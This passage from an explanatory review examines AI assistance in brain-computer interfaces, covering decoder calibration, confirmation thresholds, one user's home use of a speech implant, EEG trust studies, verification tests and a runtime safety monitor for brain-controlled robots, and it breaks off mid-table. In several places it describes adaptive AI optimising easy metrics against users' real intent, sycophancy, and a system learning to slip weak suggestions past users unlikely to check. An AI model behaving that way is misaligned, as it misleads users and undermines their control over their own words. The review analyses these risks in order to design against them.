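Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives the name "neuroadaptive overfitting" to a problem that can develop as an AI adapts to its user. The AI gets better at something easy to measure, such as speed or how readily the user accepts its suggestions, while drifting away from what the user wants in the long run. The formal condition is:

ΔP_proximal(a) > 0 while ΔG_durable(a) < 0

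Here a is assistance that changes with use, P_proximal is short-term performance, and G_durable is a longer-term goal that the evaluators specify in advance, such as intent fidelity or agency. For example, a user's output might rise from 40 to 50 sentences an hour while the share that match her meaning falls from 95% to 88%. Short-term performance then rises by 10 sentences an hour and intent fidelity falls by 7 percentage points, so the condition holds.

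The woman who wanted to go alone could run into this problem. Suppose her system bases its prior on a count of her past sentences, starting with nine that used "home" and one that used "alone". Over the next month it outputs "home" 20 times, five of them wrongly. She is tired and lets the errors stand, so the system adds all 20 to the count. The prior now favours "home" by 29 to 1. A clear attempt to say "alone", with a signal favouring it by 15 to 1, would have succeeded at the start of the month but now fails. Because she also makes fewer corrections than she used to, the system appears to have improved.

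Nagarajan limits the term to cases that meet two conditions. First, the assistance must change over repeated use in response to the user's signals or behaviour. If a fixed system helps too much, Nagarajan calls that only "over-assistance". Second, the loss must come from how the system assists and not simply from decoding errors. Nagarajan compares the problem to sycophancy in chatbots, which can learn from human feedback to put pleasing people ahead of telling the truth.

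The long-term goal may conflict with what the user wants at the moment. During rehabilitation, a robot that lifts a patient's arm makes an exercise easier to complete, but too much help can remove the effort and mistakes the patient needs to relearn the movement. Similarly, a brain stimulator that adjusts itself to relieve symptoms immediately could help the patient less over several months.

### Fast, guarded and slow assistance

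Nagarajan's proposed remedy, Slow-Fast BCI, varies how much the AI does on its own. A supervisory program selects a mode based on the strength of the neural evidence, the uncertainty, the stakes, the user's fatigue and the goals that the user or a clinician has set.

| Mode | When it applies | What the system does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Clear intent and low stakes | Completes the word or smooths the movement | Turning on a lamp |
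| Guarded | Moderate uncertainty | Shows its confidence or alternatives, limits the action, or asks for a quick confirmation | Displaying "alone" beside "home" |
| Slow | High uncertainty or high stakes | Asks for explicit confirmation, withholds the output, or returns control to the user | Sending a message that refuses medical treatment |

Nagarajan's approach is nearly the opposite of relying more on the language model when the signal is weak. Relying on the model gets more words right on average, while Nagarajan's approach preserves unusual sentences but interrupts the user. If the system asked about "home" and "alone" every time, the woman would have to answer 100 questions to get ten more sentences right, so designers need to decide when a question is worth the user's effort.

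Slow-Fast BCI is a proposal, and Nagarajan presents no trial data. The paper describes it as a "testable design framework" and leaves the thresholds to be worked out for each use. Estimating the stakes could be especially hard, since "Tell him yes" might mean accepting a cup of tea or an operation. Nagarajan suggests testing the idea by varying the assistance while keeping the decoded brain signals the same, so that any difference comes from the assistance.

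Measuring the long-term goal is also difficult. Nagarajan suggests asking users to rate their authorship after each output, but people in the choice-blindness experiments often defended choices they had never made. Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, asks in Scientific American whether users who hand over some control will find the result foreign or "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted." If they come to feel they wanted it, their ratings could stay high while the AI's influence grows. A fall in the ratings would be a useful warning, but steady ratings would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

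### The case for letting the AI do more

People without disabilities rarely insist on choosing every word themselves. They accept autocomplete, let AI draft their emails and speak through interpreters. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's words is still responsible for them. It would be unfair to hold someone who is paralysed to a stricter standard of authorship, particularly if it made them speak more slowly. A reply that arrives after the conversation has moved on may be useless, so speed can itself give a person more control over their life. Nagarajan accepts much of this, calling fast assistance essential for practical BCIs and noting that some users may choose speed over fine control.

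Assistance can also bring a movement closer to what the person intended. In *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, participants tried to steer a robotic arm around obstacles using their gaze and brain signals. Without assistance, the arm hit an obstacle in 34% of trials on average. With one form of shared control, it reached the target every time.

Synchron may be able to do something similar for selections on a screen. Its researchers say in unpublished work that they can detect an error signal just before a user picks the wrong option. Correcting the choice automatically would save time and often select what the user meant, but the system would act before the user noticed the mistake. Tom Oxley, the company's chief executive, asks whether such a feature might ever act for users without their consent.

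Many people may welcome more automation. Most measures in the kitchen study favoured it, and participants generally preferred it because it took less work. But the researchers had told them which food and drink to fetch, so they lost little by giving up control. Full automation offered only a preset menu, and someone using such a robot at home every day might care more about being able to ask for something else.

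The comparisons with autocomplete and interpreters also hold only if the person can reject the help. A phone user can ignore a suggestion and type another word, but the woman in the example may try "alone" again and get "home" again. Even well-meaning human helpers can take over without realising it. In facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm at a keyboard, controlled tests found that the helpers were producing the messages. Families had accepted those messages as the person's own, so acceptance by the people around a user is poor evidence that the words are the user's.

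The case for more assistance is strongest when users can see what the AI has added and have a practical way to say something else. For example, a speech BCI could let the user turn off word prediction and spell out "alone" letter by letter, which would be slow but only occasionally necessary. Angle describes the trade-off between agency and speed as an "interesting dial", and users should be able to adjust it. A user might let the AI finish her sentences when chatting with a friend but reduce its assistance when dictating her will. The system should not increase the assistance again just because she seems tired.

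## Matching confidence and trust to reliability

A user might let an AI finish her sentences when she chats with a friend but not when she writes her will, where a mistake would matter more. To judge when to rely on the system, she needs a good estimate of how often it is right. Engineers need the same information to decide when the system should act by itself and when it should ask her first.

### Decoder calibration and trust calibration

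Decoder calibration is the match between a decoder's confidence and how often it is right. A decoder is well calibrated at a confidence score of 90% if about 90 of every 100 sentences with that score are what the user meant. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on the system and how reliable it is. It depends on what the person does, such as which sentences they reread before sending.

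A user's trust can be poorly calibrated even when the decoder's confidence is well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose Ana's decoder is well calibrated. It prints doubtful words in grey, and those words turn out wrong about as often as its confidence implies. After a month she no longer notices the grey and sends everything, so her trust is now poorly calibrated. Ben's decoder reports 99% confidence in every sentence, though it often gets people's names wrong. He has learned this, so he rereads any sentence with a name in it and sends the rest without checking. His trust is well calibrated, although the decoder's stated confidence is useless. But if he connects the decoder to an agent that acts on any sentence above 95%, every sentence will pass without his check, and some of his emails will go to the wrong people.

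Engineers often summarise decoder calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a decoder gives 60 sentences a confidence of 95% and gets 51 of them right, which is 85%. It gives another 40 a confidence of 70% and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

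A low ECE does not make a decoder's confidence useful. A decoder that gives every sentence 80% confidence, and is right 80% of the time, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which sentences to check. Averaging can also hide poor calibration on one type of sentence. Suppose a decoder gives 100 sentences 90% confidence and gets 74 of the 75 long ones right but only 16 of the 25 short ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, even though more than a third of the short sentences are wrong.

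Confidence can also go out of date. In the earlier example, the woman tried to say "alone", but the decoder chose "home" and gave it a probability of 86%. That figure was based on her saying "home" nine times as often as "alone". If her habits change and she says the two equally often, the decoder will still give "home" a probability of 86% for the same signal, but "home" will be right only 40% of the time.

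Calculating an ECE requires knowing what the user meant. Researchers know this in a test because they chose the sentences, but at home only the user knows. This makes it harder to evaluate speech BCIs on uncertainty and usability as well as on their accuracy with stored recordings, as Khajehnejad and colleagues argue researchers should.

### When to act without asking

A system abstains when it withholds output or asks the user a question because its evidence is too weak for the stakes. The strength of evidence it needs depends on how much a question would burden the user and how much harm a mistake would do.

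Let p be the probability that a decoded sentence is right, A the cost of asking the user to confirm it, and E the cost of acting on it if it is wrong. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Asking costs A every time but, if we assume that the user always catches the error, nothing more. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × E < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A/E.

Suppose it takes the user one second to confirm a sentence and ten seconds to clear up a misunderstanding. The threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. At 95%, acting costs half a second on average, so the system should act. At 80%, it costs two seconds, so the system should ask. The threshold rises quickly with the stakes, as these invented costs illustrate:

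| What the sentence does | Cost of asking | Cost of an error | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on a lamp | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Replies to a friend | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Orders medicine | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

A rule like this could supply the thresholds that the Slow-Fast proposal leaves open, but it works only if the decoder's confidence is accurate. Suppose a decoder reports 95% confidence but is right 85% of the time, and that asking takes 1 second while a mistake loses 10. Because 95% is above the threshold, the system acts without asking. Over 100 sentences it makes 15 mistakes, which lose 150 seconds, while asking every time would have taken 100. Anyone who believed the reported confidence would have expected five mistakes and 50 lost seconds.

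A decoder can also be underconfident, giving 85% confidence when it is right 95% of the time. The user then has to confirm all 100 sentences, which takes 100 seconds, when acting without confirmation would have taken 50. Both overconfidence and underconfidence can be easy to correct. If past sentences show that the decoder is right only 85% of the time when it gives 95% confidence, engineers can relabel that 95% as 85%. The rule then works again, even though the decoder is no more accurate than before. The correction lasts until the signals drift or the user's habits change.

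Asking often fails to catch every error. If the user catches a share c of the errors, asking still leaves an expected loss of (1 − c)(1 − p) × E, and the threshold becomes 1 − A/(c × E). In the choice-blindness experiment with photographs, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. With c = 0.26 and the same A and E, the threshold falls from 90% to about 62%. Asking such a user often wastes their time. For a medicine order, though, it is better to strengthen the check, for example by naming the drug and the dose instead of asking "Is this right?"

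The drawbacks of asking for confirmation also vary from moment to moment. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that a confirmation step can prevent an unwanted utterance but takes time and can interrupt a turn in conversation. Staying silent can also do harm. If a decoder estimates only a 60% probability that someone has said "I can't breathe", it should sound the alarm, because a false alarm does much less harm than silence.

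### Casey Harrell at home

The fullest record of someone living with a speech decoder's mistakes comes from Casey Harrell, who has the UC Davis implant. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) covers the 22.6 months after his surgery in 2023 and refers to him as T15.

Harrell has 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Without the implant, he could communicate about seven words a minute through people trained to understand him, or six by typing with a head-controlled mouse. With it, he averaged 56. He produced 183,060 sentences, almost two million words, and kept working. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours. That total includes sessions before day 281, when a researcher still had to set up the equipment and stay with him, although the paper's abstract describes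 all of the hours as without researchers present. From day 281, his carers could set up the equipment, and his use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day.

In formal tests, Harrell tried to say sentences that he read on a screen. When he used his voice, at about 31 words a minute, the best decoder got 99.2% of the words right. He came to prefer moving his face without making a sound, which he found less tiring. In tests of this silent speech, he reached about 50 words a minute, with 96.5% of the words right.

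### What the 92% measures

The 92% figure for daily use is instead the share of sentences that Harrell himself rated as correct or mostly correct, including those he had first repaired. The daily numbers below are the total divided by the 444 days on which he used the system.

| Harrell's verdict | Share of sentences | On an average day of use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as decoded | 53.3% | 220 |
| Correct after he repaired it | 12.9% | 53 |
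| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 108 |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | 32 |

UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* reports that the man rated 92% of sentences "accurate or mostly correct", without mentioning that this includes sentences he corrected. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) separates the two, giving 79% as correct or mostly correct and another 13% as corrected. According to the paper's peer-review file, he changed an average of 1.33 words in sentences of about ten words, so most of the corrected sentences would probably have counted as mostly correct without the changes.

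Harrell rates a sentence "mostly correct" when at least two-thirds of its words are right, so a sentence with that rating may not get the meaning across. One example is "very decision because you will see so many jokes". The decoder produced exactly what he tried to say 53% of the time, or 66% after his repairs.

The drop from 99% to 53% exaggerates the difference between the tests and daily life, because one figure is for words and the other is for whole sentences. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if 96.5% of words were right and errors were independent, about 68% of sentences would be perfect (0.965¹⁰·⁷). Tiredness, older versions of the decoder and his habit of running several sentences together probably account for some of the remaining difference, which is still substantial.

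Nobody could check his ratings, because there was no other record of what he meant. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), an earlier study of the same implant, confirmed the intended words for 925 of 1,189 sentences, partly by asking him. The researchers could not do that for 183,000 sentences. They told him to be strict, so that "cat" for "cats" counted as an error, and explained that the decoder would learn from his ratings. Generous ratings would have made his own decoder worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time.

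### Rating, repairing and the use of context

After each sentence, Harrell could correct the words, rate the result and choose whether to have a synthetic voice read it out, so the system in effect asked him about everything. He pressed the buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second. He switched the ratings off three or four times a week, sometimes because he had moved too far from the eye tracker and sometimes because he needed to speak quickly in an emergency. In terms of the threshold rule, asking him had become more of a burden at those times.

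According to the paper's supplement, the system had a correction screen from day 227 that offered him the five most likely sentences. From day 462, he could replace single words with suggestions that suited the context. Those suggestions may leave out a word that doesn't suit the context, so it matters that he could also spell words out and, from day 565, use a full on-screen keyboard.

Harrell estimated that he completely repaired a sentence 30–40% of the times he opened the screen. His ratings suggest a similar rate of 33%, or 12.9 out of every 39, assuming he opened it for every faulty sentence except those he gave up on as incorrect. When he notices an error but can't repair it, he can decline to have the sentence spoken, but he may then have to say it again.

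On day 361 the researchers began feeding recently decoded sentences into the language model, which uses them to choose between candidates for the next sentence. Harrell says the decoder works much better with more context and does worst on sentences of three words or fewer. But errors can now carry forward from one sentence to the next, as well as within a sentence.

The system also refitted its decoder to new recordings in the background, using sentences Harrell had confirmed. It held back about a third of the new sentences as a test and adopted an update only if it did better on them. Even so, on day 412 the researchers found a major bug in the refitting code, and accuracy in daily use rose as soon as they fixed it. The timeline does not include the date the bug began. Harrell had been rating his sentences all along and could see how many were wrong, but errors caused by a software fault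 look the same on the screen as errors caused by drift, tiredness or a difficult topic.

When he dozed off with the decoder running, it occasionally detected speech he had not attempted and produced nonsense. The researchers attributed 3,714 such outputs to times when he was very tired or asleep, because the eye tracker had not registered his gaze for at least two minutes. His electrodes also recorded weaker activity at these times. A system could use either sign as a reason to abstain.

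Harrell could set the threshold for mouse clicks himself. The software checked his brain activity every hundredth of a second and clicked only if enough of the readings in a 70-millisecond window looked like a click, by default 80%. He often lowered the threshold to 60% when he started using the cursor and then mostly left it alone, presumably because he preferred an occasional stray click to having to try again.

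### What Harrell could learn, and what he had to take on trust

Harrell's answers to questions from Card and colleagues suggest that his trust in the decoder is well calibrated, though they did not set out to measure it. He can say where the decoder fails, and he told them "We are not there yet" while calling it a massive step forward.

His situation made this easier than it will be for many users. He knew what he had meant to say, and the words appeared within a quarter of a second of his attempt. To give the ratings, he compared the output with his intended words hundreds of times a day, so he had far more practice at spotting errors than someone who only notices the embarrassing ones. The errors also followed patterns that he could learn. For example, he skips the correction screen when a sentence obviously has the wrong number of sounds, because the decoding is then too far off to correct.

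The researchers also added the rating "one word wrong" at his request, and *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface they developed with him. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell and Card recall that he wanted to "kick the tires on the team" before agreeing to surgery. He now counts them as friends. Customers of a large company will rarely get to know its engineers this way.

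The privacy mode was harder for him to check. When he turned it on, a red border appeared around the screen and the decoder worked as usual, but the system saved neither his brain signals nor his sentences. He got this option on day 462, six months after he began using the system without researchers present. Until then, the system saved everything from his sessions to train later decoders. He had to rely on the people who wrote the software to know that privacy mode really saved nothing, because the border only showed which mode he had chosen and rating 183,000 sentences gave him no evidence about what was saved.

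He also writes that he "cannot fathom" life without the system, so his account of its faults is better evidence of calibrated trust than his hours of use.

### Fast advice and slow advice

Harrell could always compare the screen with what he intended. But people who take advice from an AI may not have made up their minds when the advice arrives, and an experiment with simulated drones suggests that its timing matters. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a dim landscape from a drone's point of view. When an object came into view, they had up to 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. A marker over the object turned red if an AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The researchers warned participants that the AI made mistakes.

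In some blocks of trials, the AI gave its verdict instantly and was right 78% of the time. In others it took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 78% | 90% |
| Operators' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Operators' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Operators' accuracy overall (calculated) | 79% | 87% |

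Baker and colleagues conclude that fast advice produced "blind compliance", while slow advice let people form their own impression first and then hesitate when the AI disagreed. "Blind compliance" is too strong. People who complied blindly would have been wrong every time the AI was wrong, but these operators, choosing between two answers, were right in about half of those cases.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy, because the slow AI was always the more accurate one. People may have treated the two AIs differently because one made more mistakes. Some may also have answered before the slow AI gave its verdict, in which case they weren't resisting it.

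The overall figures, which weight each row by how often the AI was right, cast some doubt on the idea that people should simply be more independent. With the fast AI, the operators did about as well as if they had obeyed it every time. With the slow AI, they would have scored 90% instead of 87% by always obeying. They needed to know which of the AI's verdicts to doubt, but the coloured marker didn't show how confident it was.

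The experiment is a reason to test whether users of a BCI that suggests replies choose differently when they see the drafts only after deciding roughly what to say. Waiting would slow replies, so it may suit a reply to a doctor better than a chat about the weather.

The operators also wore EEG caps. When the fast AI was wrong, a classifier working from their brain activity identified the object correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for their button presses. The brain signals seem to have contained some evidence that the operators' answers didn't reflect. In simulated teams of eight, adding this evidence to the members' answers raised accuracy from 74% to 82%. But Baker and colleagues ran these analyses afterwards on stored recordings, and their software picked the reaction-time limits that best separated the trials, so the results may overstate how well the classifier would perform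 in live use.

### Reading trust from brain signals

If brain activity can provide evidence that is missing from a person's answer, it may also show how much they trust the system they are using. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, which interrupts them and depends on their knowing how much they trust the system. Two EEG studies from 2025 looked for signs of trust in brain activity.

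In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people used three music recommenders that predicted, before each song, whether the listener would like it. One was right 80% of the time, one 50% and one 20%, and the listeners had to discover this for themselves. Their trust ratings followed each recommender's accuracy from the first ten songs and then stayed steady. EEG activity at the front of the head in the theta band, a slow rhythm linked to mental effort and conflict, was lowest with the 80% recommender.

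These findings don't make theta activity a reliable measure of trust. Listeners trusted the 50% recommender more than the 20% one, but their theta activity did not differ significantly between the two. The reported differences are also averages over many people and songs, so they don't show whether one person trusts one suggestion.

*Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias in human-AI teams* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 34 people judged whether 560 faces were real or AI-generated. After each judgement they saw what they believed was an AI's independent opinion, but it came from a program set to agree with them 75% of the time. At intervals they rated how reliable the AI was. Their brains responded differently to agreement and disagreement, and activity shortly before they gave their own answer varied with later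 changes in their ratings. The pattern differed a great deal from person to person, and the journal's editors judged the study's theory and design incomplete.

The EEG in this setup recorded the participants' response to the AI, not the AI's accuracy, and any such measure has the same limit. The participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing, so a program that agreed with them whether or not they were correct was also right about half the time. Any confidence they placed in it beyond that was unwarranted, and the EEG could not have revealed this.

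A brain-coupled AI could combine the decoder's confidence with signs of the user's trust. Suppose a decoder's confidence in a sentence is 60%, and the user's brain activity suggests that she is about to accept it without checking. The system could highlight the doubtful word or pause before sending. If she seemed wary of a sentence that was almost certainly right, it could show her how often similar sentences had been correct. This would need a reliable measure of one person's trust, which neither study provides, and a well-calibrated decoder. Otherwise the system would reassure her about the wrong sentences.

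A company could use the same measure to increase users' trust without improving the decoder. It could test different voices, phrasings and response times, and keep whichever produced the brain activity associated with trust. That trust would be as unwarranted as trust based on a polished interface. A system could also learn to present its less reliable suggestions when the user was unlikely to check them.

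Cheung and colleagues also found that predictions changed what people said they liked. When a recommender predicted that listeners would dislike a song they had earlier said they liked, they rated it about 0.8 points lower on a nine-point scale than when it predicted they would like it. Negative predictions from the 80% recommender had more influence than those from the 20% one. A system that predicts preferences can therefore seem more accurate, and even better calibrated, partly because people's answers move towards its predictions. This is less likely with a decoder of attempted speech, because users like Harrell usually know what they were trying to say.

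Designers could reduce the danger by letting an estimate of trust add checks but never remove them. If the software estimated that Harrell was relying on it too much, it could prompt him to confirm a sentence. Even if it estimated that he trusted it completely, it would still have to show him the words before speaking them. He would also need to know that the software was estimating his trust, and be able to turn that off.

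## How the system's behaviour can be verified

Harrell could judge his decoder's sentences because he knew what he had meant to say, but a sentence alone doesn't show how much of it came from the user's brain and how much from the language model. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) warns that a language model can produce plausible text even when the brain recording contributes little, so fluent output and high scores don't show where the information came from. Engineers and auditors can investigate this without seeing inside the model, by changing one input at a time and checking whether the output changes.

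### Removing the assistance

In an ablation test, engineers switch off one part of a system and measure how well the rest works. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a 2021 speech implant whose language model cut the median word error rate by 35 percentage points. Khajehnejad and colleagues put its final error rate at about 26%, so without the language model it would have got roughly 60% of words wrong. They also list an attempted-handwriting system that got 94% of characters right from brain signals alone, and more than 99% with a language model. If errors are independent, 94% per character means that about 73% of five-letter words (0.94⁵) would be right without the language model. Someone using the handwriting system therefore has a much better chance of writing a word the language model doesn't expect than someone using the speech implant.

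Ablation can still mislead. When the woman in the earlier example tried to say "home" 90 times and "alone" 10 times, the decoder got 60 sentences right without the language prior and 90 with it. With the prior, the decoder chose "home" every time, as the prior would have done alone, so her brain signals made no difference to the output. The score of 60 without the prior therefore doesn't mean that her signals supplied 60 of the 90 correct sentences.

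Testers can also give the copilot too much credit. The paralysed man in the UCLA experiment picked up no blocks without the copilot, but it grasped a block only after he had brought the gripper close. To find out what the user contributes, testers need to run the system without the brain signal as well as without the copilot.

### Removing the brain signal

A null-input test replaces the system's brain data with random data, or removes it, and counts how often the system still "succeeds". *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) trained models on either EEG or random noise, then tested them on both. The scores were about the same in every combination, which suggests that the models had learned the training sentences rather than how to read the EEG.

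The usual scoring method, teacher forcing, had hidden the problem. Testers give the model the correct previous words before it guesses each new one, so an early mistake doesn't affect later guesses. This at least tripled the scores. Without it, the models often began with "He was", whatever the correct text. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several prominent systems still depend on teacher forcing and produce nothing useful without it. Nobody can supply the model with the correct words when someone uses it at home, so these scores don't show how well the systems would work there. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) recommends comparing the results with those for noise of the same dimensions, making the model build on its own output, and reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes.

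A system that does as well on noise as on brain recordings is not using the brain signal. Doing badly on noise is weaker evidence that it is using the signal. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that noise may be unlike anything the model has received before, and the model may do badly for that reason alone. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses a fairer control, with real brain recordings but shuffling which recording goes with which words. If the system does much better with the matching recording, it must be using information specific to that recording.

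Other clues can also inflate a score. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* reports that the subject of a text drifts during a session, so a model can improve its guesses just by knowing how far into the session a word came. Testers can check for this by giving the model the position and no brain data.

Some systems pass such tests. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes an fMRI decoder with a strong language model. The decoder's performance fell to chance when researchers replaced its brain-based scores with random ones. When they erased the preceding text instead, performance dipped and then recovered, so the recordings were continually steering the output. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes a system that extracts key words from EEG and uses a language model to build a sentence around them. Its developers' control tests indicated that the gains depended on the key words and their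 order, not on the language model alone. An independent replication would make that finding more convincing.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the control condition. Suppose a robotic arm can fetch five objects, and the user wants the cup in 60 of 100 trials. With matching brain signals, the arm fetches the right object in 90 trials. With shuffled signals, it always fetches the cup and is still right in 60. If 58 of the 90 successes involved the cup, the other 32 came from the 40 trials in which the user wanted something else. The 80% success rate in those 40 trials measures the user's control better than the overall 90% does, because the arm could not have achieved it by always fetching the cup.

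### Varying the assistance while the signal stays the same

Engineers can also replay the same recordings through the system with different amounts of assistance. Because the brain signals are identical each time, any change in the output must come from the assistance.

Suppose a test replays 1,000 sentences whose intended words the user has confirmed, first without the language prior and then with it. The prior corrects 65 sentences but introduces errors into 15 that were decoded correctly without it. Comparing overall accuracy would show only the net gain of 50. The replay identifies the 15 sentences, so an auditor can check whether they include refusals, names or unusual requests.

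A replay can also vary the language model's context. The language model in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* started from the prompt "A patient communicates a short request to hospital staff." That prompt would help someone asking for water but hinder someone discussing football. Rerunning the same recordings with different prompts would measure the effect. The researchers also found that the best weight for the language model fell, then levelled off, as they combined more neural observations. A weight chosen for poor recordings may therefore be too high for good ones.

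Replaying stored recordings works less well for movement. If a different copilot had sent the cursor left instead of right, the user would have seen this and reacted, but the recording contains only their reaction to the original path. Comparing copilots over a whole movement requires live trials, with the amount of assistance chosen at random.

### Asking the user afterwards

At home, the only available check may be the user's own judgement of the output, such as Harrell's rating of each sentence. But people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted choices they had never made, so testers need to know how many mistakes a user catches.

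Engineers can estimate how many of the system's errors a user misses by planting errors of their own. Suppose a user agrees to let them secretly alter 100 of her sentences on the screen, provided that no altered sentence is sent, and she catches 80. She also marks 50 of her 1,000 ordinary sentences as wrong. If she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about 50 / 0.8 = 62.5 of them, so she missed 12 or 13. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because "home" in place of "alone" is much harder to notice than gibberish.

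### Keeping the components separate

All these tests are easier when engineers can separate the parts of the system. Khajehnejad and colleagues propose that speech BCIs keep three components separate so that each can be audited. The first uses the neural signal to estimate how likely each candidate sound or word is. The second is the language prior, which may draw on the conversation, the user's style and any outside information the user has explicitly permitted. The third is a decision policy, which determines whether to output a word, revise it or abstain.

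With such a system, the record of the mistake over "alone" might look like this:

| Component | What the log records |
|---|---|
| Neural evidence | Favours "alone" by 3 to 2 |
| Language prior | Favours "home" by 9 to 1 |
| Decision policy | Outputs any word above 80%; "home" has 86% |

An auditor could tell from this log that the electrodes had picked up the right word and the prior had outweighed it. Without the log, the auditor would have only the word "home" and the user's complaint.

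Some networks choose each word from the brain signal and the previous words together, so they have no separate neural estimate to record. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that combining the two makes the output more coherent but more dependent on what the network has learned about language. Auditors can still run null-input and replay tests on these networks, because the tests only require control over the inputs.

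Even a separate neural component may not rely on brain signals alone. If engineers train it on whole sentences, it can learn which sounds usually follow which, giving it its own language prior. Testers could check for this by feeding it noise and seeing whether it still produces sequences that resemble English.

### A runtime monitor for brain-controlled robots

Tests before release cannot catch a bad signal that occurs during use. A runtime monitor checks each command as it arrives and can block it. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes a monitor called GUARDIAN, which works with any decoder and takes less than a millisecond per decision.

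The decoder estimates which of four movements a person is imagining, and the system translates these into robot commands: left hand for grasp, right hand for release, feet for move and tongue for rotate. GUARDIAN then makes six checks and halts the robot if any of them fails. Three concern the brain signal:

- Uncertainty: the probabilities of the four commands must not be too evenly spread.
- Artefacts: activity between 20 and 45 hertz, where muscles interfere with EEG, must stay within 2.5 standard deviations of the person's baseline.
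- Oscillation: the most likely command must not change more than twice in the last ten readings.

The other three concern the robot's plan. The object must be within reach, the robot's position must be safe, and the step from one state to the next must be valid.

The uncertainty check first reduces the decoder's confidence, because decoders are often overconfident. For one decoder with four possible commands, it mixes 80% of the decoder's probabilities with 20% of an even split. It then calculates the entropy of the mixture on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all four commands equally likely) and halts the robot at 0.75 or above. If the decoder gives one command 70% and the others 10% each, the mixture is 61%, 13%, 13% and 13%, with an entropy of 0.79, so the robot halts. If the decoder gives one command 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.63 and the command passes the check.

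Kim and Parker Jones tested the monitor with four decoders on stored EEG from nine healthy people, 5,184 trials in all. The decoders were right in only 27% to 46% of test trials, compared with 25% for guessing. The reported "safety rate" was still 94% to 97%. The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to find out which mattered.

| Version of the monitor | Safety rate across the four decoders |
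|---|---|
| Complete | 94–97% |
| Without the oscillation check | 93–95% |
| Without the artefact check | 92–93% |
| Without the three checks on the plan | 91–93% |
| Without the uncertainty check | 85–87% |
| Without the reduction in confidence | 82–89% |
| Confidence alone | 71–78% |

The safety rate is the share of trials in which the monitor halted a wrong command or allowed a right one, which differs from the share of movements that were correct. With the most accurate decoder, the published figures imply that in every 1,000 trials the robot would carry out about 440 right commands and 37 wrong ones, while the monitor would halt 503 wrong commands and 20 right ones. About 8% of the movements would therefore be wrong, and 8% to 10% with the other decoders. The safety rate can also make a bad decoder look better than it is. If a decoder is right 27% of the time, a monitor that halts every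 command would have a safety rate of 73%.

Even these results are open to doubt. A decoder that is right 27% of the time is mostly guessing, and it's hard to see how checks for muscle noise or hesitation could pick out its correct guesses. The paper's results for confidence alone are 71–78% in one place and at most 57–70% in another. For one decoder, the listed settings average its probabilities with an even split across the options. Even a completely certain prediction would then have an entropy of 0.77 and fail the check, so the monitor should have halted every command. The paper reports that it halted 68%. GUARDIAN is more useful as a design than as evidence of how safe such a robot would be.

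The monitor can miss a wrong command if the decoder is confident in it. When Kim and Parker Jones analysed the monitor's failures, this was the most common type, at 42%. If a user wants the robot to release a cup but the decoder steadily and confidently outputs "rotate", every check passes because the signal is clean and the movement is possible. The monitor has no independent information about what the user wants. Kim and Parker Jones also leave deliberate attacks outside its scope, and acknowledge that frequent halts may frustrate users. In their tests, the monitor halted between 52% and 71% of commands.

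### Rare failures

A system may pass every test and still fail too often for daily use. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Three hundred flawless trials rule out only failure rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless trials. Harrell averaged about 270 sentences a day, including days he did not use the system. At that pace, an error that occurs once in 1,000 sentences would happen about twice a week. That rate may be tolerable for wrong words but not for messages sent to the wrong person.

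| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless trials needed | Time at 270 sentences a day |
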